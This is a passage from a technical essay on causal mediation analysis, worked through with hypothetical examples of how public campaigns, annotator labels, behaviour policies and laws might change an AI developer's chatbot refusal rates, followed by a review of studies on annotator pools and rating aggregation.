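The E term is the average refusal rate in markets that had the campaign and whose labels were at m. The P term is the share of markets without the campaign whose labels were at m. The formula combines refusal rates from the campaign markets with labels from the other markets. If the markets differ in relevant background characteristics, the analyst applies the formula within each type of market and averages the results.

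The assumptions are demanding. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists four. The first three amount to assuming that the treatment and the mediator are as good as random once the analyst adjusts for background characteristics. The fourth, used in the middle step of the derivation, connects two situations that can never both occur in the same market, and *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) points out that no study design can guarantee it.

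To see the formula at work, suppose that without the campaign half of the markets have 30% of comparisons in favour of refusal and half have 50%. Markets with the campaign refuse 27% of prompts when their labels are at 30%, and 35% when their labels are at 50%. The formula gives

(0.27 × 0.5) + (0.35 × 0.5) = 0.31,

the same figure as in the table. Subtracting the corresponding expression for E[Y(0, M(0))] gives the natural direct effect:

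NDE = Σₘ (E[Y | A = 1, M = m] − E[Y | A = 0, M = m]) × P(M = m | A = 0).

This is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each value of the mediator is without the treatment. The natural indirect effect with A at 0 is

NIE = Σₘ E[Y | A = 0, M = m] × (P(M = m | A = 1) − P(M = m | A = 0)).

It keeps the refusal rates of markets without the campaign and changes only how common each value of the labels is.

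The formula does not require linear relationships. Suppose the developer sets the refusal rate at 10% if fewer than 55% of comparisons favour refusal and at 40% otherwise, and the campaign has no direct effect. If the campaign raises the share of comparisons favouring refusal from 30% to 50% in half of the markets and from 50% to 70% in the other half, refusals rise by 30 points in the markets that cross the threshold and do not change in the rest. The average indirect effect is 15 points. A single path coefficient from labels to refusals could not represent this, because the effect of a 20-point change in labels depends on the starting level.

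### Where to count the interaction

Both 0.08 and 0.06 are correct indirect effects, but each goes with a different direct effect. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) defines a natural direct and a natural indirect effect for each level of the treatment. The direct effect with labels at their no-campaign value is 0.09, and it adds up to the total with the indirect effect for A at 1. The direct effect with labels at their campaign value is 0.39 − 0.28 = 0.11, and it adds up to the total with the indirect effect for A at 0:

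0.09 + 0.08 = 0.17

0.11 + 0.06 = 0.17.

Pearl writes the same relationship by reversing the treatment. If the campaign had never happened but the labels stayed at 60%, refusals would fall from 39% to 28%, a reverse direct effect of −0.11. The total effect is the indirect effect minus the reverse direct effect, 0.06 − (−0.11) = 0.17.

The direct effect of 9 points and the indirect effect of 6 points add up to 15 of the campaign's 17 points. The remaining 2 points equal the interaction coefficient multiplied by the change in the labels (0.10 × 0.20), and they arise only if the campaign changes the labels and also acts by other routes. Steen and Vansteelandt, following Tyler VanderWeele, describe a three-way split that lists such a remainder separately as a *mediated interactive effect*. In Robins and Greenland's original terms, a "total" direct or indirect effect includes the remainder and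 a "pure" one does not.

Which indirect effect to report depends on the question. If the campaign has already happened and the developer wants to know how much lower refusals would have been had its raters never heard of the campaign, the answer is 8 points. A campaign group planning ahead may instead want to know how much refusals would rise if it persuaded only the raters, which is 6 points.

Multiplying coefficients gives 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. This equals the indirect effect when A is 0, but it leaves out the 2 points that the interaction adds when A is 1. The coefficient on A in the equation for refusals is 0.05, so the product and the direct coefficient add up to 0.11, which is 6 points short of the total effect. Some analysts subtract the direct coefficient from the total effect instead. The two methods agree in a linear system without interactions, but here subtraction gives 0.12, twice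 the product.

An analyst who left the interaction out of the regression would get yet another estimate of the indirect effect, which would depend on the share of sampled markets that had the campaign. If half of the markets had it, and labels varied equally among markets with and without it, the estimated coefficient on labels would be about 0.35, halfway between 0.30 and 0.40, and the indirect effect would be 7 points. If three-quarters of the markets had the campaign, the indirect effect would be 7.5 points. Two careful studies of the same developer could disagree because one covered a larger share of markets with the campaign.

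### Several mediators and path-specific effects

The campaign might also prompt newspaper articles that influence the raters. There are then two paths through the labels, one from the campaign directly to the raters and one through the press. Steen and Vansteelandt describe the same structure in a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent 552 others a booklet. The workshops could improve people's mental health by helping them find work. They could also make people more confident, which could improve their mental health directly or by helping them get a job. The natural indirect effect through employment includes every path that passes through employment, whether or not confidence comes first.

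A *path-specific effect* is the effect of a treatment along one chosen path or set of paths. In Pearl's definition, arrows on the chosen paths transmit the change the treatment causes, and all other arrows transmit the values their causes would have had without the treatment.

Let L be the share of press articles about chatbots that favour refusals, and suppose that

L = 0.20 + 0.30A

M = 0.36 + 0.14A + 0.20L.

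The campaign still moves M from 0.40 to 0.60, and the equation for Y stays the same. We assume for now that the articles come out too late to be in the model's training text, so they affect refusals only through the raters. To find the effect that goes straight from the campaign to the raters, we suppose that the raters hear the campaign but the press stays as it would have been without it. M then rises to 0.36 + 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.54. With A at 0 in the equation for Y, the refusal rate is 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.54 = 0.262, which is 4.2 points above the starting rate of 22%. If only the articles change, M rises to 0.46 and the refusal rate to 0.238, so the effect through the press is 1.8 points. The two path-specific effects add up to the 6 points that labels carry with A at 0.

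If the articles reached the training text, they would affect refusals both through the raters and through that text. Pearl shows that, in general, the effect along the path from treatment to articles to raters to outcome could not then be estimated from the data, even without any confounding.

Separate mediators can also strengthen each other, as the campaign and the labels did, and then each one's share depends on the order in which the analyst removes them. For example, a different developer might tighten its rules mainly when raters and users complain about the same thing. It refuses 20% of prompts if neither labels nor user feedback change, 22% if only the labels change, 23% if only the feedback changes and 29% if both do, so the total effect is 9 points. If the analyst starts from 29% and removes the change in labels first, refusals fall to 23%, which attributes 6 points to labels and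 the remaining 3 to feedback. If the analyst removes the change in feedback first, refusals fall to 22%, which attributes 7 points to feedback and 2 to labels. The labels' share of the total effect is therefore 67% in the first analysis and 22% in the second.

With five mediators, such as labels, user feedback, revenue, law and public text, there are 120 possible orders. One way to avoid choosing an order is to use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each mediator's contribution over all of them. It would give labels 4 points and feedback 5. Shapley values always add up to the total effect, but they need not match the result of any action the developer could take. For example, if the developer ignored this year's labels, refusals would fall by 6 points rather than the 4 that the Shapley value gives to labels.

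### Why "percent mediated" misleads

Researchers often divide the indirect effect by the total effect and report the result as the percentage mediated. For the campaign this is 47% with A at 1 and 35% with A at 0, so the percentage depends on which path the interaction is counted in. It also depends on the scale. Steen and Vansteelandt show that natural effects can be expressed as ratios whose product is the total ratio. The campaign multiplies the refusal rate by 1.77, the product of 1.41 for the direct path and 1.26 for the labels. On a logarithmic scale, where these ratios add, the labels account for 40% of the effect instead of 47%.

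The percentage becomes much less useful when paths have opposite signs. Suppose a group's lobbying raises refusals by 4 points, while its members' cancelled subscriptions lower them by 3. The total effect is 1 point, so lobbying mediates 400% of it and cancellations mediate −300%. If cancellations lowered refusals by 4 points, the total would be zero and the percentages would be undefined. If cancellations lowered refusals by 5 points, lobbying would mediate −400%, although its own effect would still be 4 points. The percentage is also unreliable when the total effect is uncertain. If its 95% interval runs from −1 to 3 points, the total could be zero or close to it, and the percentage could take almost any value.

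A percentage between 0 and 100 can also hide the problem. If labels raise refusals by 5 points, cancellations lower them by 3 and a new law raises them by 1, the total effect is 3 points and the law mediates 33% of it. A reader would probably conclude that the law accounted for a third of the influence, although the labels had five times its effect and the cancellations had three times its effect in the opposite direction. Reporting each path's effect in percentage points, with its sign and its own interval, avoids this. Readers can still add the effects up if they came from a single order of subtraction.

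## The assumptions behind an indirect effect and how they fail

The mediation formula returns an indirect effect for any dataset that records a campaign, the raters' labels and the refusal rates. This number measures influence only if the campaign and the labels are both as good as random among comparable markets, and if the campaign changes nothing else that affects both labels and refusals. AI developers are likely to break both conditions.

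### Sequential ignorability

The usual statement of these conditions comes from Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*. Keep the earlier set-up, in which a developer trains a separate version of its model for each national market and the campaign runs in some of them. Let X stand for characteristics of a market that predate the campaign, such as its language and average income. *Sequential ignorability* requires that

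{Y(a′, m), M(a)} ⊥ A | X

Y(a′, m) ⊥ M(a) | A = a, X

for every level m of the labels, and for a and a′ equal to 0 or 1. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "among markets with the same".

The top line assumes that, among similar markets, knowing where the campaign ran does not help predict what the labels and refusals would be with or without it. Choosing the markets by lottery guarantees this, but choosing those where the campaign group expects an easy win does not. The bottom line assumes that, among similar markets with the same campaign status, a market's labels do not help predict what its refusal rate would be at any given level of labels, as if the labels had been assigned at random. A developer that hires cautious raters in the same markets where it writes cautious system prompts would violate this assumption.

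Imai and colleagues add a condition that statisticians call *positivity*:

P(A = a | X) > 0 and P(M = m | A = a, X) > 0.

Every type of market must have some chance of getting the campaign and some chance of not getting it, and every level of the labels must be possible in both cases. Suppose at least 55% of comparisons favour refusal in every market with the campaign, and fewer than 55% do in every market without it. The mediation formula then requires the refusal rate in campaign markets where, for example, 40% of comparisons favour refusal, but no such markets exist. A regression will still produce an estimate by extrapolating beyond the data.

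When a and a′ differ, the bottom line also contains the *cross-world assumption*, which Steen and Vansteelandt write separately as

Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a′).

When a is 1 and a′ is 0, this assumption lets the mediation formula combine labels from markets without the campaign and refusal rates from markets with it. The formula's earlier result, a 31% refusal rate, would be wrong if the markets with the strictest raters were also the ones where the campaign made the developer most responsive to labels.

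### What a randomised campaign leaves open

Assigning the campaign by lottery guarantees the assumption in the top line but not the one in the bottom line. Imai and colleagues illustrate this with a 1997 experiment by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, who showed 136 students one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report treated the rally as a free-speech issue and the other as a threat to public order. The researchers thought the public-order report would make students care more about order and therefore tolerate the rally less. They could randomise the report but not how much each student cared about order. Conservative students might care more about order and also be more sympathetic to the Klan, whichever report they saw.

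Data from a trial that randomises only the treatment cannot reveal hidden confounding between the mediator and the outcome. Imai and colleagues prove that, in the standard linear model, such data are compatible with any amount of this confounding, and therefore with an indirect effect of any size and either sign. A larger trial narrows the interval around the estimate but does not reduce the bias from confounding.

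Randomising the labels as well would help a great deal, though it would still not test the cross-world assumption. The developer would learn the average refusal rate for each combination of campaign and labels, and would know from the ordinary trial how raters label with and without the campaign. But in a market that has the campaign, the developer can never observe what the raters would have done without it. Steen and Vansteelandt explain that analysts can make the assumption without noticing, because it follows automatically from reading a causal graph as a set of equations, each with its own independent source of chance. Two analysts could draw the same graph and predict the same result for every possible experiment, and still disagree about whether the assumption holds.

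### The behaviour policy as a recanting witness

Some failures remain even if an analyst assumes cross-world independence. Suppose a campaign by parents leads a developer to rewrite the rule on dieting advice in its behaviour policy. The developer copies the new rule into its annotators' instructions, and they begin to prefer refusals. It also adds the rule to the system prompt, which raises refusals immediately, without any training. The policy, which the campaign changed, is now a common cause of the labels and the refusals.

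An analyst who ignores the policy will attribute to the labels refusals that the system prompt produced. Adjusting for the policy by comparing only markets that share it doesn't work either, because this removes the influence that reached the raters through their instructions, which is part of the effect through the labels. To isolate that effect, the analyst would need the policy to take two values at once. The raters' instructions would have to follow the policy as it would be with the campaign, while the system prompt followed the policy as it would be without the campaign.

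Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call such a variable a *recanting witness*, after a witness who tells one story and then another. Their criterion applies to any effect along a chosen set of paths. A variable R, other than the treatment, is a recanting witness if

- a chosen path runs from the treatment to R,
- a chosen path runs from R to the outcome, and
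- another path from R to the outcome is not among the chosen ones.

If there is such a variable, the effect along the chosen paths is not *identifiable*, which means that two different values of it can fit the same data perfectly, even if the data include the results of every possible experiment on the variables in the graph. If there is no such variable, and no hidden common causes, the effect is identifiable. Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, so nobody can calculate how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. The corresponding effect for painkillers can be calculated, because in this model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

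A hypothetical set of 100 markets shows how the behaviour policy causes the same trouble. Each market has a strict or a lenient policy, which determines both its system prompt and, through the instructions, its labels. The campaign affects nothing else. The developer has tested the system prompts and the labels in every combination and found these refusal rates:

| | Lenient labels | Strict labels |
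|---|---|---|
| Lenient system prompt | 20% | 25% |
| Strict system prompt | 25% | 50% |

A randomised trial shows that 20 of the 100 markets would have a strict policy without the campaign and 50 would with it. The campaign therefore raises the average refusal rate from 26% to 35%, a total effect of 9 percentage points. But the trial cannot show which markets switch. Perhaps 30 lenient markets turn strict and the others stay as they were. Or perhaps managers in all 20 markets that would otherwise be strict resent the pressure and relax their policy, while 50 lenient markets turn strict.

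| | No backlash | Backlash |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient markets that turn strict | 30 | 50 |
| Strict markets that turn lenient | 0 | 20 |
| Strict markets with the campaign | 50 | 50 |
| Total effect | 9 points | 9 points |
| Effect through the labels | 1.5 points | −2.5 points |

The effect through the labels is the change in refusals if every market kept the system prompt it would have had without the campaign but got the labels it would have had with the campaign. Without a backlash, 30 markets with lenient prompts get strict labels, and their refusals rise from 20% to 25%, an average increase of 1.5 points over all 100 markets. With a backlash, refusals rise by 5 points in 50 markets, but 20 markets with strict prompts get lenient labels and their refusals fall from 50% to 25%, so the average change is −2.5 points. No experiment on these markets could distinguish the two cases, even though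 the annotators' contribution is positive in one and negative in the other.

The difficulty arises because prompts and labels interact. If strict labels added 5 points whatever the system prompt, the effect would be 1.5 points in both columns. Avin and colleagues note that linear models avoid the problem in this way. But the absence of an interaction is an assumption about the developer's training process, and the developer would have to test it.

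### Leadership views, secret labels and copied models

Executives' opinions can cause a similar conflict even when the campaign doesn't affect them. If the head of a regional office worries about eating disorders, she may hire cautious raters and also approve a cautious system prompt. Randomising the campaign spreads such managers evenly between the two groups of markets, so they don't bias the estimate of the total effect. They can still bias the estimate of the indirect effect, because the analyst has to combine labels from one set of markets with refusal rates from another as though the same manager had been in charge of both.

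Steen and Vansteelandt describe Ilya Shpitser's extension of the criterion, which covers this case. A *district* is a set of variables linked by hidden common causes. The whole district acts as a recanting witness if a chosen path and an unchosen path both enter it directly from the treatment. Here the labels and the refusals form a district, and the campaign affects both.

They also show that measuring a step between the campaign and the labels can solve the problem. Suppose the campaign affects labels only by changing how many hours of safety training the raters get, the hours affect refusals only through the labels, and the manager's views don't influence the hours. The analyst can then use the hours in place of the labels. But this solution fails if even one rater changes her mind because of the news, and a manager who cares about safety would probably also have views on training, which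 could influence the hours.

Outsiders rarely see the labels, but they might estimate them by asking volunteers to follow leaked instructions. If half of the variation in these estimates among markets with the same campaign status is random noise, a linear regression will estimate the labels' effect at about half its true size. An indirect effect of 6 points will appear as 3 points, and the other 3 will be counted in the direct effect. If the errors depend on the campaign, for example because the developer releases its instructions only where parents have complained, the estimated indirect effect can be too high or too low.

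Everything so far also assumes that a market's refusals depend only on its own campaign and its own labels. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption *interference*. It is a particular problem when the units are rival developers, because one developer can copy another's written policy or train on another model's outputs, which engineers call *distillation*. Suppose a campaign raises refusals by 8 points at one company, and a competitor the campaign never reached distils that company's model and picks up half of the change. Comparing the two companies then shows an effect of only 4 points. The distillation also distorts the split between paths, because the competitor's refusals rose while its own annotators' labels stayed the same. An analyst could treat the two companies as a single unit, but that would reduce an already small number of units.

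### A handful of developers

Imai and colleagues tested their estimators on simulated data in which sequential ignorability held exactly and the true indirect effect was 0.675. With 50 units, the method that assumes least about the shape of the relationships had a typical error of 1.03, larger than the effect itself. Its 95% intervals contained the true value only 82% of the time. With 500 units, the typical error fell to 0.29 and the intervals contained the true value 92% of the time.

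Only a few companies train leading chatbots. If a lottery chose three of six companies for a campaign to target, there would be 20 possible selections. Even if the targeted companies ended up with the three highest refusal rates, the one-sided p-value would be 1 in 20, and that is for the total effect, before splitting it into direct and indirect parts. Dividing each company into national markets would add rows to the dataset but little information, because the markets share executives, training methods and usually a base model. Positivity is also hard to satisfy with six companies, because an analyst is unlikely to find a targeted company whose labels match those of an untargeted one.

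### Anticipation

Developers can respond to a law before it passes. Suppose legislators, under pressure from parents, announce a bill in January. The developer expects it to pass and tightens its system prompt in March, which raises refusals from 20% to 26%. The bill becomes law in September, and refusals rise to 27%. An analyst whose mediator is "the law is in force" will attribute 1 point to the law and 6 points to a direct effect of the parents' pressure, although the company would have done nothing without the prospect of the law. If the bill fails, the mediator never changes, and the analyst will count the whole effect as direct.

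The estimated effect of a law can even have the wrong sign. Legislators may drop a bill because companies have already done what it would require. Refusals would then rise most in places that never passed such a law, and a regression would suggest that these laws reduce refusals.

Using the expected law as the mediator is better in principle. An analyst could date the law from when legislators announce the bill, or use a prediction market's odds that it will pass. But these measure public expectations, and the analyst needs those of the company's own lawyers. The expectation may also be a recanting witness. A company that expects a law may tighten its model and also lobby against the bill, so its expectation affects refusals both directly and through the law. Anticipation also distorts simple before-and-after comparisons, because the "before" period already contains some of the response.

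### Remedies and their prices

The simplest remedy for a recanting witness is to treat it and the mediator as one. In the example with 100 markets, the policy and the labels together account for all 9 points, and a randomised trial is enough to establish this. But the analyst can no longer tell whether annotators mattered. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of research on prenatal care in *Proximal Path-Specific Inference*. Care may prevent premature births by reducing pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy, and it may also lead women to stop smoking. A joint effect through smoking and pre-eclampsia mixes a social mechanism with a biological one.

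Alternatively, the analyst can give up on the full effect through the labels and estimate only the path that skips the policy, on which the campaign persuades the raters themselves. With B for the policy, the average refusal rate if only this path were active is

Σ E[Y | A = 0, B = b, M = m] × P(M = m | A = 1, B = b) × P(B = b | A = 0),

summed over every policy b and every level m of the labels. The formula takes policies and refusal rates from markets without the campaign, and takes from the campaign markets only how raters label under a given policy. For the 100 markets it gives 26%, the same rate as without the campaign. The effect along this path is therefore zero, because the campaign reached raters only through their instructions.

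This narrower effect can have the opposite sign to the full one. Bai and colleagues report that earlier analyses of American birth records found adequate prenatal care *increased* premature births through pre-eclampsia. One explanation is that care prompts women to quit smoking, and withdrawal makes pre-eclampsia worse. Care could then look harmful even if it reduced pre-eclampsia in every other way. Similarly, a campaign could make parents stricter when they rate answers, but also lead a nervous developer to write instructions that ask for fewer refusals of harmless dieting questions.

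*Interventional effects* still measure the full effect through the labels but define it differently. Each market gets labels drawn at random, first from those that occur with the campaign and then from those that occur without it, and the effect is the difference in refusals. This difference doesn't depend on which markets switch policy. Strict labels are 30 percentage points more common in the first draw. With the campaign off in every other respect, they add 5 points to refusals in the 80% of markets with lenient prompts and 25 points in the other 20%, an average of 9 points. The effect is therefore 0.30 × 9 = 2.7 points, with or without a backlash.

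The interventional effect is an odd sort of mediated effect, though, because it depends on giving markets other markets' labels. The statistician Caleb Miles has objected that it can be non-zero even when the treatment affects no individual through the mediator. Suppose that in half of the markets, the campaign raises the share of comparisons favouring refusal from 40% to 80%, but the developer throws those labels away. In the other half, the developer uses the labels, and each extra percentage point in that share adds half a point to the refusal rate, but the campaign never reaches the raters and the share stays at 40%. The campaign therefore changes no market's refusals through its labels. But labels drawn at random from all the markets average 60% with the campaign and 40% without it. With those labels, refusals would rise by 10 points in the markets that use labels and not at all in the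 others, so the interventional effect is 5 points. An analyst who knew which markets throw labels away could draw within each kind of market and get zero, but only if the markets already differed in this way before the campaign.

*Separable effects* avoid imaginary worlds by dividing the treatment into parts that could each be delivered separately. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) argues that this respects the rule "no causation without manipulation" and lets a future randomised trial test claims about mediation. For example, a campaign group could send leaflets to raters in some markets and letters to the developer's policy staff in others. The results would show the effects of the leaflets and of the letters, which may be all the group wants to know. They would not separate the effect through labels from the effect through system prompts, because a letter that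 changes the policy changes both. Only the developer could separate those, by giving its raters the new instructions while keeping the old system prompt.

Iván Díaz made a more recent proposal, *recanting twins*, in 2023. A twin is a random draw from the values that the witness takes under a given treatment. Where a path-specific effect would need the policy to take two values at once, one of them comes from the twin. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* that the total effect then splits into four path effects and a fifth term that reflects the witness's double role. In the 100 markets, the path from the policy through the labels accounts for 2.7 points, the path through the system prompt for 4.5, and the fifth term for 1.8. The two paths that don't involve the policy contribute nothing, so the total is 9.

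Recanting twins avoid Miles's objection, because the effect along a path is always zero if the path affects no individual. They also match the ordinary path-specific effects when the outcome is linear and the witness and the mediator do not interact. In other cases they can mislead. For example, the 2.7 points for the labels has the wrong sign if there was a backlash. Le and colleagues found that, in 320 simulated settings across four scenarios, the two kinds of effect differed in sign 5% to 43% of the time and ranked the paths differently 15% to 56% of the time. The disagreement depended strongly on how the witness's value with the treatment relates to its value without it, which no trial can reveal. The signs are guaranteed to agree only if each path pushes every unit in the same direction, which a backlash rules out.

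The two *proximal* methods published in 2026 use measured proxies for variables that the analyst cannot see. Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, assume that the witness is hidden, as an internal policy often is, and need two proxies for it. One could be the number of safety staff the company advertises for, provided that hiring is unrelated to labels or refusals once we know the policy and whether the campaign ran. The other could be the wording of the company's help pages, provided that the campaign affects it only through the policy and that it has no other link with the labels or the hiring.

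The analyst looks for a function of the help-page wording and the labels whose average matches the average refusal rate at every level of hiring. Since hiring is related to refusals only through the policy, a function that matches at every level of hiring should also match for every version of the policy. The analyst can therefore use the function in place of the policy in the calculation. The proxies must vary enough to reflect every difference in the policy, so if the policy has four versions, each proxy needs at least four values. Wu and colleagues still assume cross-world independence, and they recover only the path that skips the policy.

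The method of Bai and colleagues, by contrast, requires the analyst to observe the policy, but it allows a hidden cause, such as leaders' views, to affect the campaign's choice of markets, the policy, the labels and the refusals. It uses proxies for the hidden cause, which could include how often a regional manager spoke about safety before the campaign and how cautious the company's unrelated image generator is in that market. Most people who study AI companies from outside can observe neither the policy nor the leaders' views, so they do not meet the conditions of either method.

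### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Since no data can confirm sequential ignorability, Imai and colleagues recommend calculating how badly it would have to fail to overturn a result. Their method uses the linear model without an interaction, and assumes that the campaign is as good as random. The indirect effect is

a × (s_Y / s_M) × [r − ρ √((1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²))].

Here a is the campaign's effect on the labels. After the campaign's average effect is removed from the labels and the refusal rate, s_M and s_Y are their standard deviations across markets, and r is the correlation between the labels and the refusal rate. All of these can be estimated. The remaining quantity, ρ, is the correlation between the error terms in the equations for the labels and the refusals. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero, and a hidden common cause makes it positive or negative.

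Let the campaign raise the share of comparisons favouring refusal by 20 points, with s_M equal to 10 points, s_Y equal to 6 points and r equal to 0.5. The formula then gives these indirect effects:

| ρ | Indirect effect |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 8.1 points |
| 0 | 6.0 points |
| 0.1 | 5.0 points |
| 0.3 | 2.7 points |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −1.8 points |

The effect is zero when ρ equals r, so in this example a correlation of 0.5 would eliminate it. For a single hidden cause, ρ² equals the share of the unexplained variation in the labels that the cause accounts for, multiplied by the corresponding share for refusals. For ρ to reach 0.5, this product must be 0.25, so leaders' views would have to account for half of the unexplained variation in both, or for 30% of one and 83% of the other. If they accounted for less than a quarter of either, they could not reduce the effect to zero. If they accounted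 for 28% of each, they would halve it. Half of each seems plausible in a company where the same few people approve the raters' instructions and the system prompts.

Sampling error makes the result more fragile. With 40 markets, the 95% interval for r runs from about 0.22 to 0.70, so a hidden cause that explained 22% of the unexplained variation in both labels and refusals would be enough to make the data compatible with no indirect effect.

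A hidden cause can make an estimated indirect effect too small or too large, depending on the direction of its influence. In the Ku Klux Klan experiment, the public-order report appeared to make students care more about order and so lower their tolerance by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale. Imai and colleagues found that ρ would have to be −0.68 to eliminate this effect, or −0.49 after allowing for sampling error. Political ideology was the obvious candidate for a hidden cause, but conservatism probably increases both concern for order and tolerance of the Klan, which makes ρ positive, so adjusting for it would make the estimated effect larger. A manager who worries about eating disorders is a more serious problem for the chatbot estimate, because her views push labels and refusals in the same direction and so inflate it.

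The method covers only hidden causes that predate the campaign, so it can't be used for a behaviour policy that the campaign changed. For the 100 markets, the analyst can instead work out every pattern of switching that fits the trial. Between 30 and 50 lenient markets turned strict, which puts the effect through the labels between −2.5 and 1.5 points. Running the trial in more markets would not narrow this range.

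## Annotator pools as a path from groups to models

Researchers can experiment on the path through annotators more easily than on the others. They can recruit raters from different groups, train a copy of the same model on each group's ratings and compare the results. A difference between groups passes through several steps before it affects the model's answers. The developer recruits and instructs raters, the raters judge answers, and the developer combines conflicting judgements. A training method then uses the combined judgements to change the model, and the changes show up in its answers to new prompts. Any of these steps can shrink, enlarge or reverse the difference.

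*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers most of these steps in one study. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers to prompts about gender. An uncensored chatbot wrote the answers, sometimes instructed to reply as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person, so their quality varied widely. Participants rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that each answer was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, helpful and stereotypical. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers. The researchers then fine-tuned seven open models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, on different selections of the ratings.

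### Recruitment and instructions

Ali and colleagues hired annotators through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They accepted only people with approval ratings above 95%, and removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving careless answers. Of those who remained, 54% called themselves liberal or rather liberal and 19% conservative or rather conservative. Only 46 people were over 60.

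Commercial developers may also screen for opinions. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes how OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI favoured applicants whose judgements matched those of its own researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. Suppose a company's test passes 80% of the parents who share its relaxed view of dieting advice and 40% of those who want more refusals. If the stricter parents' share of applicants rises from 40% to 60%, their share of the parents who pass rises from 25% to 43%. That is an increase of 18 percentage points, almost as large as the 20-point increase among applicants, although strict parents remain under-represented. The number of parents who pass also falls, from 64 to 56 per 100 applicants, which reduces parents' overall weight in the pool.

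The instructions then determine whether raters should use their own preferences at all. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. As an *extension* of the designers, they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. As a source of *evidence*, raters help the designers learn either a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or what a community believes. As an *authority*, raters decide how the model should behave, much as a representative assembly would, and their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree.

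These roles imply different targets for pass-through. If raters are an extension of the designers, a change in parents' opinions should not change the labels. If raters have authority, or supply evidence about public opinion, the labels should change when public opinion does, and the pool has to resemble the public. If raters supply evidence about facts, parents' opinions should affect the labels only to the extent that parents know something other people don't, such as how a teenager might misuse a diet plan.

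Developers do not always give annotators a single role. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. But their instructions asked raters to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, without specifying whose idea of harm to use. Some raters presumably applied company policy and others their own standards. A group's opinions could reach the labels only through the raters who used their own standards. Anthropic's early work fits the evidence role better, since it mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. But its staff discussed hard cases with the raters in a chat channel, which mixed the company's judgements with theirs. If instructions repeat the behaviour policy and that policy also shapes the system prompt, the policy becomes a recanting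 witness.

Raters can also misunderstand the task. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) analyses a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. They were supposed to judge the chatbot's final response, but the analysis indicates they judged the whole conversation. A mistake like this could reverse a group's influence. If a user asks how to live on 300 calories a day and the chatbot refuses to answer, a worried parent might mark the exchange as unsafe because of the question. Training on that label would discourage the refusal the parent wanted.

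### What group membership predicts about ratings

Ali and colleagues compared groups using a regression that adjusted for country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness (recognising and considering the user's feelings) were 27% higher than liberals', and Black participants' odds were 44% higher than White participants'. *Just a strange pic* (2025) similarly reports that women rated AI-generated images as more harmful than men did, both to themselves and to others.

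Gaps in odds look larger than the corresponding gaps in opinion. If 40% of women call an answer toxic and men's odds of doing so are 18% lower, then about 35% of men call it toxic. People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. For toxicity ratings it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, with women and men both at 0.38. A model trained on "conservative feedback" therefore learns from people who often contradict one another. The alphas are uncertain for the smaller groups. The 138 Black participants gave 690 ratings in total, on answers drawn at random from 1,761, so only about 100 answers would have had two or more Black raters.

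Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, give more reason to doubt that demographic groups have distinctive preferences for a model to learn. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 American annotators gave 147,297 ratings of texts for qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and safety. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open model, to predict how a given annotator would rate a given text, using the same kind of output layer as many reward models. Giving the model the annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions slightly, but giving it an ID number for the annotator improved them much more.

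Neither kind of information helped with annotators whose ratings were absent from the training data. The demographic details had mainly helped with people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the dataset, because that combination identified them individually. The model had learned how certain individuals rate texts, but very little about how groups such as women or graduates do.

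This need not contradict the gaps that Ali and colleagues found. If 40% of women and 35% of men call an answer toxic, knowing a rater's gender barely helps to predict one rating, but the difference could still affect a model trained on thousands of ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues also had no data on political views. Their results do suggest that individuals matter a lot in a small pool. Participants in the study by Ali and colleagues rated only five answers each, so no one person had much influence. If a developer gets most of its labels from 40 people, replacing five of them could change the model, whatever groups they belong to. This also complicates comparisons before and after a change of annotation vendor.

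### Combining ratings that conflict

Participants disagreed about 85% of the answers in the study by Ali and colleagues. Many developers respond to such disagreements by first discarding raters who seem unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) shows that this changes the overall ratings as well as the amount of noise. In its data, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half. With small samples of raters, removing the inconsistent ones raised average ratings and reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

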